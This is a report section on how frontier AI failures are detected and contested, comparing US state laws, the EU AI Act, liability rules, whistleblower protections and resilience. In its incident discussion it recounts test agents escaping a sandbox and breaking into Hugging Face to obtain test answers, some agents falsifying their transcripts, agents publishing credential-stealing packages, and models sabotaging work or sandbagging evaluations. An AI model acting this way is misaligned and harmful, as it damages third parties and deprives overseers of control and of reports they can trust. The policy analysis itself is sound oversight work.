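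A repeat audit can check whether a company has kept its promise. Facebook had said it would stop discriminating in how it showed job and housing advertisements, but later audits found that the problem continued. Complaints alone could hardly have revealed this, because most people who never saw a job advertisement would not have known they had missed one.

Complaints can still help regulators decide what to audit when they can't examine everything. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the results of their next inspections. They also cite evidence that people in poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems through 311 systems. A city that chose its audits only from 311 reports would tend to overlook problems in those neighbourhoods.

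## Oversight of frontier models

Some failures of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have no victim until it is too late to prevent the harm. A biased hiring tool, by contrast, harms an applicant as soon as it rejects her, even if she never learns why. When no one has been harmed yet, someone other than the affected party has to look for the fault, and governments disagree about who that should be.

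### Who could complain

Suppose a chatbot tells a man to take too much of a medicine, and he falls ill. He is an affected party, and he probably still has the conversation in his account, so he can trace the cause once he suspects the chatbot. But he may blame the medicine itself or the condition he was treating. If he gave the dose to his young daughter instead, she would be the one harmed, and she would never have seen the conversation.

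An AI agent can also harm an organisation that never used it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and put the agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

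Unlike the Philadelphia police, who overlooked Claude's false tip, Hugging Face detected the breach itself. It announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but the public did not learn whose models were involved until OpenAI disclosed five days later that they were its own. At the time, Arnold and Llerena listed how OpenAI had detected the breach among the unanswered questions, so it was unclear which company had noticed first.

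Most victims of such an intrusion would be less well equipped than Hugging Face. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of free software, with hundreds of packages in May 2026, some of which tried to steal users' login details. A programmer who lost a password this way would have had little chance of tracing the theft to an AI company.

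If a model sabotages work inside the company that built it, the company is the first to be harmed. It has the logs to trace the damage, but somebody must first notice a flaw in code that looks normal. The company may then prefer to fix the problem quietly.

A model may have a dangerous capability that nobody has used, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon. Contestation can't begin until that capability causes harm.

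| Failure | Affected party | Would they notice? | Could they trace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | The user, or someone in the user's care | Sometimes, if the harm is sudden | Usually, if the conversation survives |
| An agent's intrusion | The system's owner and its users | Often, if the owner has security staff | Often only with the developer's help |
| Sabotage inside the developer | The developer, and later its users | Rarely | The developer could, but users could not |
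| A dangerous capability not yet used | Nobody | No | No |

### Three state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, served as a model for later laws in New York and Illinois. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of the duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

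The developer therefore audits the model itself before release, using standards it wrote. The state doesn't approve the model, but it can act if the developer fails to publish the documents, makes misleading statements or breaks its own framework. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden (2026), compares the three laws, as does the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the penalty in California.

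| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Private lawsuits under the law | No express bar, but only the attorney general can seek penalties | Barred | Barred |

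A penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and far less for the biggest companies. In Shavell's terms, such a penalty gives a developer little extra reason to take care, though the embarrassment of a public case might give it more.

The laws also give contestation a very small role. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets members of the public report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports, but it only "may" review those from the public. The reporting rules don't require the developer to tell the victim, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. If an AI agent attacked a company's servers, the company might therefore learn nothing from a report about the attack.

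The victim could try other laws, but that may be difficult too. The Institute for Law & AI sees a plausible argument for applying the main US anti-hacking law to the recent intrusions, but courts would have to decide what intent the law requires of a company whose agents did the hacking.

### Did OpenAI have to report the breach?

The Hugging Face breach shows how much depends on the definition of an incident. Arnold and Llerena reviewed the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in the state laws and found that three require harm to a person, such as bodily injury. One of the three covers the results of a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. (Levi and colleagues give the number for New York as 100 people.) Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so none of the three applied.

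The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's agents evaded a restriction, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this from OpenAI. The test was designed to measure hacking, and nobody had planned for an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the increased risk would be hardest to establish, and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

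They object that a developer often can't know whether an incident shows increased risk until someone has investigated it, although reports exist partly so that incidents can be investigated. The size threshold is also a problem, because public information doesn't confirm whether the unreleased model, which did most of the damage, used enough computing power to count as a frontier model.

Sabotage inside a developer could fit the category for deception, at least if it happened during ordinary work. If a model committed sabotage in a test that auditors designed to elicit it, the developer wouldn't have to report it as an incident. This exception avoids punishing developers for testing for sabotage, but the state may not hear about the clearest warnings. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of the risks from using models internally. The Institute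 for Law & AI points out that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit of large frontier developers. From January 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year. They must give the auditor access to the materials it reasonably needs and publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

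The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of the law, tries to protect the auditor's independence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. These rules are useful, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. It can dismiss a critical auditor the next year, as X did after FTI's audit.

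The Illinois audit mostly examines whether a company has followed the law and its own framework. An auditor could find that a developer had run every test it promised, even if those tests would miss a dangerous capability. The audit is also yearly, which makes it a poor substitute for a check before release. Anthropic released three versions of its Fable model between June and November 2026, so an auditor would often be examining decisions about models that users had already replaced.

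California has prepared for more AI auditing but does not yet require it of frontier developers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state passed two laws in September. One sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not do audits that state law requires. A software trade association objected that California was inventing its own standards while national and international ones were still being developed. OpenAI supported both laws.

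### Reports without investigations

*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), published by the legal website Lawfare, criticizes state laws for requiring developers to report incidents without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A report under SB 53 includes the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Developers may send more information later but don't have to.

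That would tell an official very little about the Hugging Face breach. To judge how worrying it was, an investigator would need to know how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had received and whether anything similar had happened before. The answers are in the developer's records, but the developer may delete or overwrite these in the ordinary course of business. Even complete records may mislead, because some of the agents in the breach falsified their transcripts.

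The Institute for Law & AI has proposed letting California's emergency office demand records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts, and publish its findings. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years and report near misses. They would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, because a company that must report only the incidents it discovers has an incentive not to look for them.

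These powers would take up developers' time, and a small agency might struggle to use them. But in aviation and medicine, investigators often learn more from one well-documented accident than from a hundred brief notices. Outsiders can't trace the cause of an intrusion or internal sabotage, so the developer's records may be the only evidence.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives a more favourable account of SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, and those that wait may expose people to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose information that officials can use to check their claims.

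On this view, much depends on how California carries out the law, including how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. The Carnegie report calls SB 53 a critical first step but says California needs to strengthen independent evaluation and get enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that handles incident reports.

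The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favors starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) is more critical, arguing that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

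The disagreement is partly about what counts as verification. Published frameworks have some value because they let outsiders compare a company's promises with its public conduct. But an official who reads a summary can't tell whether the developer left out an alarming test result. SB 53 can produce evidence, as its supporters say, but for now the companies decide most of what that evidence contains.

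California may soon go further. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for independent testing during training, development and use. The state would set minimum standards and could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. None of this is law yet. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that four lawmakers have drafted bills and that Newsom planned an order to help agencies prepare for them. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put independent verification and "real shutdown authority" into law.

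### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act gives a regulator more power to examine models itself. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to run tests on them, including adversarial tests, and to reduce any serious risks they find. Developers must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Like a police patrol, the Commission can act without waiting for a victim, but it doesn't license models before release.

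The reporting duty is less clear than the penalties. The act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI explains that lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular purpose and didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so a break-in that damages no equipment might not count.

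The Commission's guidelines are broader and include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. This makes sense because reporting is meant to tell the regulator about emerging risks. But the guidelines don't bind courts or companies. It is also unclear whether the act applies when a developer uses a model only internally. In the Hugging Face case, GPT-5.6 Sol went on public sale on July 9, after the incident had begun, which made it easier to argue that the act applied.

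OpenAI reported that breach to the AI Office but not the RubyGems incident, and it hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The legal uncertainty may be one reason. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the Commission clarify the duty to report and be more lenient with companies that report all their incidents, much as aviation regulators protect people who report mistakes.

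The AI Act also gives individuals two rights. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with reason to think someone has broken the act can complain to a national market surveillance authority. The complainant doesn't have to be a victim, so a campaign group could report a problem it had searched for, as digiQ did with hate speech. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work, and Article 85 doesn't guarantee a ruling or a remedy. The Commission, which has the main responsibility for general-purpose models, may have to take over a complaint about the model itself.

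Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The loan applicant whose parental leave counted as unemployment could use it to ask what part the score played in her refusal. It does little for frontier failures, because a chatbot's bad advice or an agent's intrusion is not normally a decision of this kind, and people can't ask for an explanation of sabotage they don't know about.

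### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on voluntary promises. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to deadlines under an accord signed in September 2026. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

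The pledges will put outside auditors in the companies a year before the Illinois requirement takes effect, and they cover most of the leading American developers. But a company only has to hire an auditor by the December deadline, and the audit itself has no completion date. Because the pledges are voluntary, a company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty. The government could still criticise it publicly, and investors and customers might ask why its competitors had managed to comply.

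The accord could be better than it looks if the auditors get deep access and publish what they find. Otherwise, the audits could be as shallow as HireVue's.

### Suing under the new European rules

From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier for people to sue over physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm or damage to their private property. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers only products that reach the market after that date, so the 1985 rules still govern earlier models.

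The man who took the wrong dose would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect made him ill, but he would no longer have to rely only on his own copy of the conversation. Under Article 9, if he shows that his claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets.

Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the man only needs to show that a defect, or its connection to his illness, is likely. The developer can try to rebut each presumption.

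Under these rules, an auditor who finds that a product broke a safety rule may give a later claimant the evidence needed to win. The threat of a presumption also gives developers a reason to keep records, a reason the American state laws mostly don't provide.

However, a court might decide that bad advice doesn't make a chatbot defective. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. An Austrian newspaper once advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held under the old rules that the newspaper wasn't a defective product. A chatbot is different because it generates advice in response to a particular person, and chatbot software now counts as a product. Courts haven't yet decided how much these differences matter.

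A developer can also avoid liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes this defence. The defence weakens the directive for unforeseen failures, where claims were supposed to have an advantage over tests. Hugging Face couldn't claim under the directive, because only individuals can. Nor could anyone claim for sabotage that has not yet injured anyone, or for a capability that has not been used.

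### Whistleblowers

An employee who learns that a developer has hidden a dangerous test result is neither an auditor nor a victim. In cases of sabotage or unused capabilities, that employee may be the only person outside management who both knows about the problem and has a reason to disclose it. Employees exposed Judge Daugherty's corrupt benefit decisions, and they may also expose what a frontier developer hides.

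SB 53 prohibits retaliation against covered employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. It also lets employees sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees. Illinois has similar protections, and Connecticut began to introduce its own in October 2026. New York's law has no such protections, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act.

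The Illinois text may protect only some employees, because it defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer on another team who came across evidence of sabotage might have to rely on other laws.

Whistleblowers are good at exposing information that a company has and conceals, such as a failed test or an unreported incident, but they are much less useful for a flaw that no human has seen. If AI agents take over more of a developer's work, fewer employees will be able to notice such flaws. Tips also need an investigator who can check them, because an employee may have misunderstood a result or have a grudge. Better investigative powers would therefore make whistleblowers more effective too.

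### Approval before release

The strongest argument for making developers get permission before they release a model is that it may have dangerous capabilities. If someone uses it to carry out a biological attack, a complaint afterwards cannot undo the harm. The developer would have to show that its model was safe, as it would under the licences that Malgieri and Pasquale propose, whereas under SB 53 or the White House accord it can decide for itself whether the model is safe.

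But an approval is unreliable if the test behind it is. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposal for a mandatory step before release, noting that there are no agreed methods for evaluating self-improvement, loss of control or even the ability to help with weapons. Under the proposal, a federal agency would develop the methods later, together with the companies whose models they would test. The proposal also left "severe risk" undefined, although several provisions depended on the term. Without a clear standard, a regulator might approve nearly everything or delay harmless models for months.

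A model can detect a test or hide its abilities, as in the experiments on sandbagging, so an unsafe model could pass. If hospitals or banks then drop their own precautions because the regulator approved it, the approval could do more harm than having no approval process.

Checking a model only at release may be too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and one of the two models involved wasn't intended for the public. A licence needed only for release would not have prevented this. California's proposal to require independent checks at every stage is better suited to the problem, but testing a model for dangerous skills can itself be dangerous. The rules would have to cover how securely a developer contains a model before anyone tests it.

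### Liability and insurance

Supporters of liability can reply that regulators don't have to define every danger in advance. A developer that must pay for harm has a reason to look for problems no official has thought of. This argument is strong in cases of harmful advice and many intrusions, where there is a victim and the losses are usually small enough for a large company to pay.

Liability is a much weaker deterrent when a catastrophe would cost more than the developer owns, as Shavell's model shows. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) argues that courts should award extra damages for smaller harms that came close to being catastrophic. The Hugging Face breach might be an example, if a court found that the same failure could have led to something far worse. The developer would then have to pay for some of the risk while it still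 had money and there were still victims to receive it. However, judges would have to estimate how likely the disaster had been, and undetected sabotage would produce no near miss to punish.

Compulsory insurance could help when a company lacks the assets to pay for the harm it causes. It could also lead to inspections, because an insurer that expects to pay for failures may refuse to cover a company with poor security or charge it more. Fire insurers have long inspected buildings for this reason. But insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. A failure in one widely used model could also lead to claims from thousands of customers at once, a kind of risk insurers try to avoid. They would probably limit their cover, leaving the worst losses to governments or the victims.

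### Resilience

Another response is to assume that some failures will get past every audit and complaints office, and to limit the damage they can do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their position lies between expecting superintelligence to remake the world and defending the status quo. They regard AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume it must lead to superintelligence.

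Resilience has an advantage over both detection strategies because a defence can work even when nobody knows which model caused the problem. A hospital with an independent check on prescriptions can stop a wrong dose whether it came from a chatbot or a tired doctor. A company that keeps offline backups can restore its files after an attack by a criminal, a foreign government or an agent that escaped from a test. Hugging Face's ability to detect an intruder was useful even though the company hadn't known about OpenAI's test.

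Good defences can also make some otherwise irreversible harms reversible. If files are backed up, for example, deleting them causes a nuisance rather than a permanent loss. This helps contestation, because a late complaint can then still lead to a full remedy.

Other harms can't be undone. A hospital can prepare for an epidemic, but it can't bring back the first patients to die, and an AI model may find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. The case for resilience is therefore stronger if institutions have time to adapt, as Kapoor and colleagues expect, than if a single release can suddenly make a new kind of attack possible.

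Defenders also need to know what to prepare for. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability gave software companies a reason to strengthen their systems. Delaying a dangerous model's release by a few months does more good if hospitals, utilities and software companies use the time to repair their systems.
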